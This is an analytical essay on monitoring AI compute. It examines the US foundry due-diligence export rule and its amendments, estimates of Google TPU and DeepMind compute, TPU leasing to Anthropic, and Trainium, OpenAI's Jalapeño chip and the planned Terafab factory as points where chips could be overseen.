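Every three months the foundry reports each authorised designer's name and address, its chips and the quantity sold. It also completes a vetting form covering whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it appears on a US blacklist and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. A freight company as the final destination is also a warning sign. The foundry may not go ahead with the sale until it has resolved each warning sign.

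Once BIS approves a designer, the foundry no longer has to file these reports about it.

### Two imaginary orders

Suppose a hyperscaler such as Amazon orders 10,000 wafers of its own AI accelerator on TSMC's 3 nm process. Because Amazon is an approved designer, TSMC can rely on Amazon's own statement of the chip's export class and doesn't have to count transistors or complete the vetting form. The accelerator is still a controlled chip, so sending it to China would need a licence, but sending it to a data centre in Ohio would not. The same would apply if Broadcom or Marvell placed the order as a design partner, since both are also approved. The order could produce hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents without appearing in any of TSMC's quarterly reports to BIS.

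Suppose a two-year-old company in Singapore orders a 650 mm² die made at 7 nm, saying it is for processing video. The company isn't on the approved list, and Singapore isn't in either group of countries whose designers can be authorised. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the die would have about 58 billion transistors, nearly twice the limit. TSMC would have to refuse the order or apply for a licence, in which case BIS would ask who wanted such a large chip. Sophgo's order would have failed in the same way.

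The Singapore company might try to get round this by putting two 300 mm² dies, each with about 27 billion transistors, in one package, for a total of 54 billion. An approved packager would count both dies and couldn't give the confirmation TSMC needs. An unlisted packager could give a false count, but TSMC couldn't use that count to rebut the presumption.

The rule is weaker if the company moves its headquarters to the Netherlands, which is in one of the qualifying groups. TSMC could then treat it as an authorised designer and make even the large die, as long as it completed the vetting form and reported the quantities. If the company had a hidden Chinese owner, the main safeguard would be TSMC's investigation. BIS would at least see the order in a quarterly report and could start asking questions before the company had received 3 million dies.

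### Amendments since January 2025

The foundry rule soon ran into legal trouble because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement that had first appeared in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had described the two rules as working together. The Diffusion Rule dealt with smuggling through third countries, and the foundry rule dealt with access through chip factories.

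Moolenaar warned in his letter that foundries might conclude that the foundry requirement had also lapsed. They could then ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks. He said that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. He asked BIS to confirm that the licence requirement still applied or to restore it in a new rule.

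Designers originally had to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 or lose their authorised status. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that, authorised status lasts only 180 days from the date of a designer's application. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 made the biggest changes. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the worldwide licence requirement and kept the foundry presumption, but made the presumption harder to rebut for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the available ways to rebut it now depend on where the designer and its ultimate parent are. The Singapore company in the example could previously have ordered a small chip without a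 licence if an approved packager confirmed the transistor count, but it may have lost that option because Singapore is now one of the places where AI chips need a licence.

Within days of the change, TSMC halted Chinese customers' affected orders at 16 nm and below until the customers obtained licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers could still generally use TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips needed neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging.

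Before the change, TSMC could check certain Chinese designs itself and ship those that fell outside the export controls. One source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November. Reuters couldn't verify the arrangements. If the account is right, neither the November 2024 order nor the January 2025 rule had closed TSMC's 7 nm process to Chinese AI companies. This may be because a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can still do useful AI work.

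In its new guidance, TSMC also tells staff to examine customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. These checks extend to orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. They might have drawn more attention to Sophgo's order, although a blacklisted buyer can hide behind a company with no ownership link to it.

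### Costs and other foundries

The rule's main drawback is that most chips made on these processes have nothing to do with training AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, noted that 16 nm and 14 nm processes are about a decade old and that the new controls threaten chips for phones, televisions and cars. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, reported that an industry source quoted by the Financial Times thought the US government would probably license phone chips but that the delay could seriously disrupt production.

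BIS's own estimate of the burden is very low. It expected the April extension to bring 75 more requests for its opinion, requiring 38 hours of paperwork in total. That figure covers only the time needed to file the requests, and a phone maker that waits two months for its processor loses far more than it spends on forms. The burden also falls mostly on newcomers. A start-up with a legitimate design has to persuade BIS or a foundry that it is trustworthy, while its largest competitors have been on the approved list from the beginning.

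A stronger version of this complaint is that customers will move to foundries that BIS can't supervise. They gain little by moving from TSMC to Samsung, because Samsung also uses American technology and follows the same rule. 박 reports that Samsung, too, told Chinese customers that it would stop some shipments until they had licences. The Financial Times named TikTok's owner ByteDance and the AI chip business of the search company Baidu as Samsung customers, but the amount of production affected is unknown. South Korean companies still expect to lose business. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described worries that the limits on confirmation by approved packagers would hurt Samsung's foundry and the country's packaging firms.

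Chinese designers that lose access to TSMC are more likely to turn to SMIC in Shanghai, which already makes dies for Huawei. SMIC has much less advanced capacity than TSMC, so for now a designer that has to switch will probably get fewer and slower chips. In the longer run, the rule sends SMIC customers that would have preferred TSMC, and their money can help SMIC expand.

Apart from its commercial cost, restricting Chinese companies' orders at TSMC makes their compute harder to oversee, because a US agency can demand records of orders at TSMC but not at SMIC. If BIS only wanted to know how much compute these companies have, it might do better to let them keep ordering from TSMC and require TSMC to report the quantities. It chose to restrict supply instead, which is reasonable if compute is the main obstacle for Chinese developers, but gives up some knowledge of the chips they use.

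### A checkpoint for chips that no vendor sells

Location software from an American chip vendor could not have exposed the Sophgo order, because Huawei designs the Ascend and supplies its firmware. But Huawei needed a foundry to make the dies, and TSMC had a customer's name, a wafer count and a die size on file before it made any of them.

The foundry rule makes use of chip designers' dependence on a few foundries. It covers chips based on their manufacturing process, whether the designer plans to sell them, rent them out or keep them all, so it applies to custom accelerators as well as Nvidia's GPUs. BIS chose to collect reports from foundries because so few can make advanced chips, and because they can help check a much larger number of designers and packagers. Foundries are probably the best source for an authority that wants to know about every large AI chip project outside China.

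The weak point is timing, because TechInsights found the die only after TSMC had made the wafers, when it was too late to refuse the order.

The rule also collects little information about the largest users of advanced chips. It exempts approved designers from quarterly reports, and those designers include Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which together use most of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging. BIS may learn how many chips a small Dutch company ordered last quarter without learning how many TPUs Google ordered. This makes sense for a rule against smuggling to China, since Google is unlikely to smuggle chips, but a regulator of frontier AI would care more about Google's orders than the small company's.

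One export rule, the January 2026 policy on sales of H200-class chips to China, does require licence applicants to state how many units of the product they have already shipped in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The requirement applies to one product at a time, and only when its maker wants to sell it to China, so Google does not have to report this number for a TPU that it keeps for itself.

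BIS could close part of the gap without changing the structure of the rule. It reserved the power to impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packagers that raise national security or foreign policy concerns. TSMC already knows the quantities, so the reports would be little extra work for it. The harder problem, as with location checks, is that BIS's authority comes from export law. BIS might be able to ask about wafers that TSMC makes in Taiwan for an American company, but a chip made and packaged in Arizona and installed in Ohio is never exported.

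## Google's TPU: designer, owner and user in one company

The foundry rule's quarterly reports leave out Google's TPUs, most of which stay in Google's own data centres. If companies that design, own and use their chips can escape compute monitoring, Google should be the clearest example.

The evidence only partly supports that expectation. Researchers outside Google can estimate how many TPUs exist about as well as they can estimate a large company's stock of Nvidia GPUs. They know much less about how much of this compute goes to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But they know just as little about how much of Meta's compute goes to its AI laboratory, which uses chips from Nvidia and AMD.

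### From TSMC to Gemini

Google has used TPUs since 2015. In April 2026 it announced an eighth generation with two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference (running finished models for users). Google designs the chip, with Broadcom as its main design partner, and writes the compiler. TSMC makes the chip. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Broadcom extended its role in 2026 with a long-term agreement covering future TPU generations and networking parts for Google's racks.

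Google is also adding partners. In August 2026 it agreed with Marvell to design custom chips for its TPU systems, in a deal tied to a stock warrant worth up to $12.2 billion (Hart 2026, *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*). Hart adds that Google is reportedly working with AMD on accelerators that combine a TPU with a general-purpose processor.

The last sale in this supply chain is Broadcom's delivery of finished chips to Google. Google then installs and connects the TPUs, schedules the work and trains Gemini. Google's managers allocate compute to DeepMind internally, whereas OpenAI has to rent its compute from a cloud company.

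Google designs, owns and uses its TPUs, which removes some of the outsiders that proposals for compute oversight rely on. No vendor can require Google to run location software as a condition of its next shipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that a compute provider check a developer's notification before a large training run, but here Google would be checking itself. No outside cloud provider can cut off DeepMind's service either. Outsiders' main remaining power over Google is to refuse it new chips.

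### How many TPUs exist

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents of AI chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute and more than any other company. TPUs made up almost 4 million of the total, and Nvidia GPUs made up the rest. The middle 90% of estimates from Epoch AI's model for the TPU share ran from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

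The top of the range for Google's TPUs is about 1.5 times the bottom. For its Nvidia GPUs, the range runs from 0.95 to 1.58 million, a ratio of about 1.7. The chips Google designed for itself were therefore slightly easier to count than the ones it bought.

Ownership of TPUs is easier to estimate than ownership of Nvidia's chips because Nvidia has many more customers. Epoch AI used Broadcom's disclosures to estimate that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, and credited every TPU to Google because almost no one else owned any. Nvidia publishes its total sales, which Epoch AI divided among buyers using analysts' estimates and Nvidia's occasional remarks about its largest customers. Epoch AI couldn't fully break down the ownership of about a quarter of Nvidia's compute.

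Sales through intermediaries are even harder to track. Epoch AI's estimate of the Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 ranges from 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Custom chips remove one useful check on compute estimates. Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia for AI compute, so Epoch AI could compare their estimated GPU purchases with their reported capital spending. Google's capital spending covers both GPUs and TPU data centres, so it is a weaker check on estimates of either.

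Outsiders can also track new TPU shipments with only a short delay. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the compute shipped in the previous quarter. Broadcom therefore shipped about 3 million H100-equivalents in six months, compared with the fewer than 4 million that Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

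This method works because Google relies on a partner, Broadcom, that reports its sales to investors. If Google divided the work among Broadcom, Marvell and others, analysts would have to piece the total together from several companies' accounts. If it ordered directly from TSMC, Broadcom's revenue would no longer help them. A regulator that could demand records from TSMC and the memory makers would lose much less information in either case, since Google currently has no other way to get the dies, packaging and memory in such volumes.

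### How much of it DeepMind uses

The number of chips Google owns is only the starting point for estimating how much compute its AI laboratory has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column divides the high end of each estimate by the low end.

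| Developer | Who owns most of its chips | Median | 90% range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cloud companies | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google, its parent | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | Cloud companies | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, its parent | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, its parent | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |

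DeepMind may have had more compute than any of its competitors, or it may have had less than Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates DeepMind's compute in steps, which shows where the uncertainty comes from.

Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation, with a range of 2.62 to 4.55 million. This is about 69% of Google's total stock of about 4.98 million, because some chips were still in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, which has a large effect on the estimate because Google was buying chips so quickly.

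The last step is to estimate DeepMind's share of the working chips. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI counts part of that half towards DeepMind because Google Cloud runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half.

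DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Multiplying 3.42 million by 46% gives the median of about 1.58 million. But DeepMind's share of the cloud half could be from 20% to 61%, and its share of the internal half from 40% to 81%, so its share of the total ranges from 32% to 67%.

Uncertainty about DeepMind's compute comes far more from its share of Google's compute than from the number of chips Google owns. If Google published the exact share, and it was 46%, DeepMind's range would narrow to between 1.2 and 2.1 million H100-equivalents. The ratio of the high end to the low end would be 1.7, the same as OpenAI's. If Google instead published the exact number of chips it owned and kept the share secret, the ratio would fall only from 2.5 to about 2.4, assuming the errors in each step are independent. A regulator that learned the exact number of TPUs from Broadcom and TSMC would therefore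 know little more about DeepMind's compute.

Epoch AI also used Alphabet's spending to estimate DeepMind's compute. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion in costs for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly for shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year and used about half of its compute, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, for that work. DeepMind pays less for each unit of compute because it mostly uses TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. The spending therefore suggests that DeepMind had something like a million H100-equivalents for research alone. But Alphabet's figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

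SemiAnalysis estimated that training and research at DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement. If half of the compute went to Google Cloud, only 10% would remain for the consumer version of Gemini, search, advertising, translation, maps and self-driving cars. One figure may be wrong, or they may measure different things. Ashkenazi didn't say whether Google measured its split in electrical power, dollars or computing speed.

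### Meta's laboratory and its Nvidia chips

Meta Superintelligence Labs is a good test of whether Google's custom chips cause this uncertainty. Meta makes some chips of its own, but so few in 2025 that Epoch AI left them out. It held about 1.8 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia and 0.5 million from AMD. Nvidia and AMD both sell chips to many customers and publish their revenue.

Yet Meta's ratio is 2.7, slightly higher than DeepMind's. Epoch AI estimates Meta's working chips about as precisely as Google's, with a ratio of about 1.7, but is again less sure how the company divides them. Meta's advertising and social media businesses run large recommender systems on the same kind of hardware as its language models, and Epoch AI thinks the laboratory gets between 33% and 81% of the chips in use.

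In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than to generative AI. Core business includes recommender systems but also spending unrelated to AI. Suppose generative AI received 49% of all capital spending. If 70% of the total went to AI, generative AI took 70% of the AI spending. If only 60% went to AI, it took 82%. Meta's "most" might also mean 70% instead of 51%, in which case generative AI's share would be far smaller. The statement is therefore compatible with almost any split of AI spending that Epoch AI considers plausible.

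Epoch AI attributes the wide ranges for Google and Meta to uncertainty about how each company divides compute between its AI laboratories and other uses. Google's other uses include renting chips to customers.

The other three developers show that the width of the range does not depend only on whether a developer owns or rents its compute. SpaceXAI belongs to the company that owns its chips, and its range is the narrowest of the five. (The *Documentation* gives slightly higher figures, 0.59 to 0.79 million, but the ratio is still 1.3.) Its parent, SpaceX, has described its two large data-centre campuses in detail, and Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory was their only user until May 2026. Anthropic rents its compute, but its ratio was 2.0. Epoch AI had to rely heavily on an OpenAI memo to investors that estimated Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI's range is narrower because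 it published its power capacity for three years in a row.

A developer's compute seems hard to estimate from outside when its parent company has other profitable uses for the same chips and doesn't publish how it divides them. Google and Meta meet both conditions, regardless of who designs their chips.

The comparison covers five companies, and the ratios partly reflect how confident Epoch AI's researchers were in their estimates. They called their estimate of Meta's split "pretty rough" and described an earlier figure for DeepMind as a fairly unprincipled guess. The sample also has no company that trained mainly on custom chips and had no other use for them, so it can't fully separate the two causes. Still, the evidence is strong enough to reject the simple version of the worry, that a company disappears from view once it stops buying from Nvidia.

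### Does integration hide compute?

The best argument that it does is that Google can reassign its own chips internally. If it had moved a tenth of its working chips from advertising to Gemini at the end of 2025, DeepMind would have gained about 340,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of SpaceXAI's total, without a purchase, a building permit or a contract. To gain as much, OpenAI would have had to sign an agreement with a cloud company that had the capacity, and journalists and investors would probably have heard about it.

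Integration also leaves a regulator with only one account of how a company uses its chips. When OpenAI rents chips from Oracle, the regulator can ask both companies how many and compare the answers, but no second company can confirm how Google uses its own TPUs. Google would struggle to hide a large number of TPUs, because a false total would have to match Broadcom's deliveries, TSMC's wafer records and the electricity bills. However, moving chips from advertising to Gemini changes none of those records, so they can't expose a false figure for DeepMind's share.

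A single owner is easier to question than a long list of buyers. Nvidia's customers include dozens of neoclouds, some of which resell to customers whose owners are hard to identify. Google, a US company, holds the purchase records for its TPUs, the list of buildings that contain them, and the logs of what they ran. It also has large businesses that it wouldn't want to put at risk by lying to the government. A law that required Google to report would immediately cover about a quarter of the world's compute, and the regulator wouldn't have to trace resales.

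Google evidently has the information, since Ashkenazi could give the split between Google Cloud and everything else, but it has not had to publish more. When Anthropic prepared to list its shares, it told investors how much of its compute bill went to research and how much to serving customers, as Downing reported. Alphabet is already publicly traded, but DeepMind is only one part of the company, and Alphabet publishes no such breakdown for it.

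A reporting rule would need careful definitions. Google Search now shows answers written by a Gemini model, and Google could count the compute behind them as search or as frontier AI. DeepMind's research may also improve Google's advertising systems. Epoch AI admits it isn't sure where to draw these lines. If a regulator left the definitions to Google, the company could honestly report a figure far too low for the regulator's purposes, and Meta could do the same.

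The argument for integration is therefore stronger for counting chips than for tracking their use. Companies outside Google can already confirm how many TPUs it receives. Finding out what DeepMind does with them requires a legal duty to report and some way for inspectors to check the logs, as it would if Google bought every chip from Nvidia.

### Selling and renting TPUs

In 2025 Google began arranging to supply TPUs to other companies' data centres, which brings more outsiders into the chain. Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, and Anthropic and Google confirmed the order that October.

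The first TPUs reached customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Google earned little from these orders at first and didn't name the customers. By the third quarter, sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google Cloud's revenue, which more than doubled to $30.7 billion (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A system includes networking, storage, compilers and other software as well as the chips.

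Anthropic's contracts are by far the largest disclosed. According to *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026), its filing for the stock market listing includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion of commitments to Google Cloud. Anthropic also expects it could spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU compute between 2028 and 2031. Parekh adds these up to about $400 billion, half of Anthropic's total commitments, though the filing doesn't show how much of the Google Cloud commitments is for TPUs.

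The sums have been rising quickly. On 1 October Reuters had reported the Broadcom leases at $125.2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). An amended filing in November raised Anthropic's commitment to Google to at least $121.3 billion, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

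Google is gaining other TPU customers. Epoch AI lists a reported six-year, $10 billion contract for Meta to rent compute from Google, and Patel and colleagues named Meta as a large TPU customer. Parekh cites a report that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs on undisclosed terms. Oracle will rent out both versions of the eighth-generation TPU from 2027, becoming the first large cloud company other than Google to offer TPUs.

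These deals let outsiders estimate a developer's compute from public documents, which they cannot do for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom covers about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs provided about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment at the end of 2025. If the 3.5 gigawatts refers only to computing equipment and the new chips are no more efficient, Anthropic would get about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much compute as all the TPUs Google owned at that time. Newer TPUs will probably provide more per megawatt.

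The deals also help outsiders estimate DeepMind's compute by subtraction, because a chip that Anthropic rents can't be training Gemini. If every outside customer's use of Google Cloud were public, DeepMind's share of the cloud half would be known, and the ratio for DeepMind would fall from 2.5 to roughly 2. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about the internal half, which has no customer use to subtract.

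Published contracts are still a poor substitute for a register of chips because they usually give dollars or gigawatts rather than the number and type of accelerators. Broadcom gave no dollar amounts when it announced its part in the Anthropic deal in a securities filing in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated the revenue at $21 billion for 2026 and $42 billion for 2027. Anthropic's figures are public because it wanted to sell shares, and a developer that stays private does not have to publish its own.

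Selling TPUs also makes it harder to identify their owners. Epoch AI could credit every TPU to Google in its 2025 figures, but it plans to revisit that method now that Broadcom is supplying outside customers directly. The financing makes ownership even harder to trace. Forkast reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged $71 billion of debt for Anthropic's chip leases through special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold certain assets and debts. Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' future value. By mid-2026 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, while it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year (Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026)).

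A regulator who asked for the owner of a particular TPU in 2027 might therefore get the name of a financing company that has never run a model. The regulator would have to trace the lease to learn that Anthropic was using the chip. These records would exist, and the lenders would have good reason to keep them accurate because the chips are collateral for their loans.

Export rules won't apply to most of these chips, since Anthropic (2026) said the vast majority of the new capacity will be in the United States.

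The contracts also give Google and Broadcom influence over a competitor's compute. Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its leases, and Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's position as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to compute. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

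Google's own laboratory gets priority when TPUs are short. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in July that the priority was to allocate enough compute to compete at the frontier, and that TPU sales would depend partly on what Google's own frontier models needed. Google is the world's largest owner of AI compute but still doesn't have enough for itself. According to Epoch AI, it was due to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026.

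These arrangements make Anthropic easier to restrict than DeepMind. A government could limit Anthropic's training by ordering Google, Broadcom or Amazon to withhold capacity, and could compare Anthropic's account of its computing use with theirs. To limit DeepMind's training, it would have to order Google to restrict its own lab and rely on Google's records to check compliance.

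## Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceXAI: three other ways to control a chip

Other American companies combine different stages of the chip supply chain from those Google does. Amazon designs its own chip, Trainium, and owns the data centres that house it, but the most important developer using it, Anthropic, is a separate company. OpenAI has designed a chip that other companies make, assemble and house. Elon Musk's planned factory, Terafab, would put chip manufacturing under the same control as SpaceXAI, the AI laboratory owned by his rocket company, SpaceX.

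| | Trainium, as Anthropic uses it | OpenAI's Jalapeño | Terafab's chips (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip | OpenAI, with Broadcom | Musk's companies |
| Maker of the dies | TSMC | TSMC | Terafab |
| Where the chips run | Amazon's data centres | Data centres of Microsoft and other partners | SpaceX's satellites, Tesla's cars and robots |
| Who outside the developer would know how many exist | Amazon, TSMC, memory makers, Marvell and Alchip | Broadcom, TSMC, Celestica, Microsoft and other hosts | Nobody for certain, though suppliers could estimate |

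### Trainium and its tenants

Anthropic rents Trainium chips from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, so a regulator could check Anthropic's account of its Trainium compute against Amazon's. A regulator could not do the same for Google DeepMind.

Amazon isn't a neutral source, however, because it both rents computing to Anthropic and owns shares in it, and would lose on both if a regulator restricted Anthropic's computing. Amazon (2026) reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from its Anthropic investments for the third quarter of 2025.

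Amazon's public statements give only a rough idea of how many chips it has. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is about 2.25 million chips a year, but the figure appears to include GPUs that Amazon buys from Nvidia. A year's installations would equal roughly 1.5 million H100s if every chip were a Trainium2, and more than 5 million if every chip were an Nvidia B200. Outsiders who don't know the mix can't tell which estimate is closer.

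Several other companies could help narrow the range. TSMC and the memory makers know what Amazon ordered, and Marvell and Alchip know about the versions they worked on. Amazon (2026) announced in September that Wiwynn, a server manufacturer, was expanding a Texas factory that builds custom hardware for Amazon's infrastructure. If that hardware includes Trainium servers, Wiwynn would know how many it has built.

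Jassy said that customers kept asking for Trainium outside AWS and that Amazon intended to offer it there in late 2027, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) trace the plan to a reorganisation in December 2025, when Amazon moved its chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, out of the cloud business into a separate organisation with its own profit and loss account. They think Amazon can make a strong case to buyers because rival chip sellers charge very large markups.

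If Amazon sold Trainium chips, a regulator would lose some information, because buyers who installed them in their own data centers would take over the usage records and control that Amazon now has by hosting the chips. Sales would also create new records, such as invoices. If Amazon went on to publish the chip unit's revenue, outsiders could estimate Trainium production as they now estimate TPU production from Broadcom's accounts.

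Amazon also develops its own models. In early December it released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. No rental contract with another company covers this work, so a regulator would depend on Amazon's own records for information about it, as it depends on Google's for Gemini.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an inference accelerator designed from scratch for language models. Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplies the networking chips. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributes the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on its 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, so OpenAI now competes with Google, Amazon and Nvidia for TSMC's capacity.

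In June, engineering samples were running models in the laboratory, and OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of the year. By August, it expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). It was well into developing a second version and had begun planning a third.

OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, and that its own models sped up the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that design work began in mid-2024, about two years before the unveiling. They visited OpenAI's laboratories at its invitation, tested the chip and rated it better than Nvidia's Blackwell.

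Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that "Microsoft and other partners" would be involved in the gigawatt-scale data centres for the chip. Microsoft has its own accelerator, Maia, but it matters more here as OpenAI's host. A host has to supply power and cooling to every rack, so it can count the racks even if it neither designed nor bought the chips.

OpenAI and Broadcom agreed in October 2025 to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips, which Tech Digest compared to the power needs of more than eight million American households. Epoch AI estimated that Google's TPUs provide 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would provide about 10 million H100-equivalents, or around half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Newer chips should provide more compute per megawatt, but the two companies have so far delivered only a tiny part of the plan.

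Jalapeño was meant for inference rather than training, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others to develop its models. Compute oversight should still cover the chip, because it could free other chips for research. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using roughly half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for research and development. If Jalapeño took over the rest of the work, OpenAI could almost double its research compute without buying another GPU. OpenAI could also use an inference chip for part of a training run. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from their scores, and producing the answers is inference.

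*OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had also disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung. Investors sold Broadcom's shares on the news, though Ehsan questioned whether Samsung had taken any business from Broadcom. Samsung has its own foundry and makes high-bandwidth memory, so if it handled a later OpenAI chip from design to packaging, it would hold records that Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers now hold separately.

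### Broadcom as a checkpoint

Broadcom is the design partner for both Jalapeño and Google's TPUs, and Anthropic leases TPU systems through it. Broadcom knows who ordered each batch of chips, how many it delivered and when. Its TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026, an estimated 2 million H100-equivalents, exceeded all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Because Broadcom can withhold deliveries as well as track them, it is a full checkpoint.

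The monitoring proposals described earlier rely on chip sellers, foundries, cloud companies and data centres, but none relies on design partners. A custom accelerator often has no seller. The US foundry rule comes closest to dealing with this problem, since Broadcom and Marvell are on its list of approved designers, but foundries don't have to report those designers' orders.

Broadcom publishes its revenue but very little about individual customers, and it kept the financial terms of both the OpenAI agreement and Anthropic's TPU deal private. Analysts therefore have to estimate prices to convert revenue into chip counts, which worked fairly well when nearly all the chips were Google's. Suppose Broadcom earned $20 billion in a quarter from two customers, and charged one $10,000 a chip and the other $20,000. An analyst who knew both prices but not the revenue split could say only that Broadcom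 had sold between 1 million and 2 million chips. Each new customer makes the public estimate less accurate, though Broadcom still has exact records.

A regulator could solve this by requiring design partners to report their deliveries by customer every quarter. Broadcom and Marvell are both American, and between them they work for Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Epoch AI thinks Broadcom may also have ordered packaging for Meta. If so, its reports would show how many of Meta's own accelerators (MTIA) exist, which Meta's purchases from Nvidia and AMD can't show.

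Such reports would have gaps. Amazon does much of the design work on Trainium itself, so its partners may see only part of the production. A customer that disliked the reporting could move to a foreign partner, such as Taiwan's Alchip, or deal directly with TSMC. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking into a chip of its own, and it could choose any of these routes. Broadcom, a lender to Anthropic, also has its own interests to protect. Requiring design partners to report would work best as a cross-check on TSMC's records, which cover chips regardless of how the customer ordered them.

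### What exists of Terafab

The idea of Terafab surfaced at a Tesla shareholder meeting in November 2025. In March 2026 Musk's companies announced a roughly $20 billion factory near Austin, Texas, and Intel joined in April. In May a public notice in Grimes County, also in Texas, listed a cost of at least $55 billion, and up to $119 billion if SpaceX builds every phase, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026). By August the estimated initial investment was $16.8 billion, for a site with 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*.

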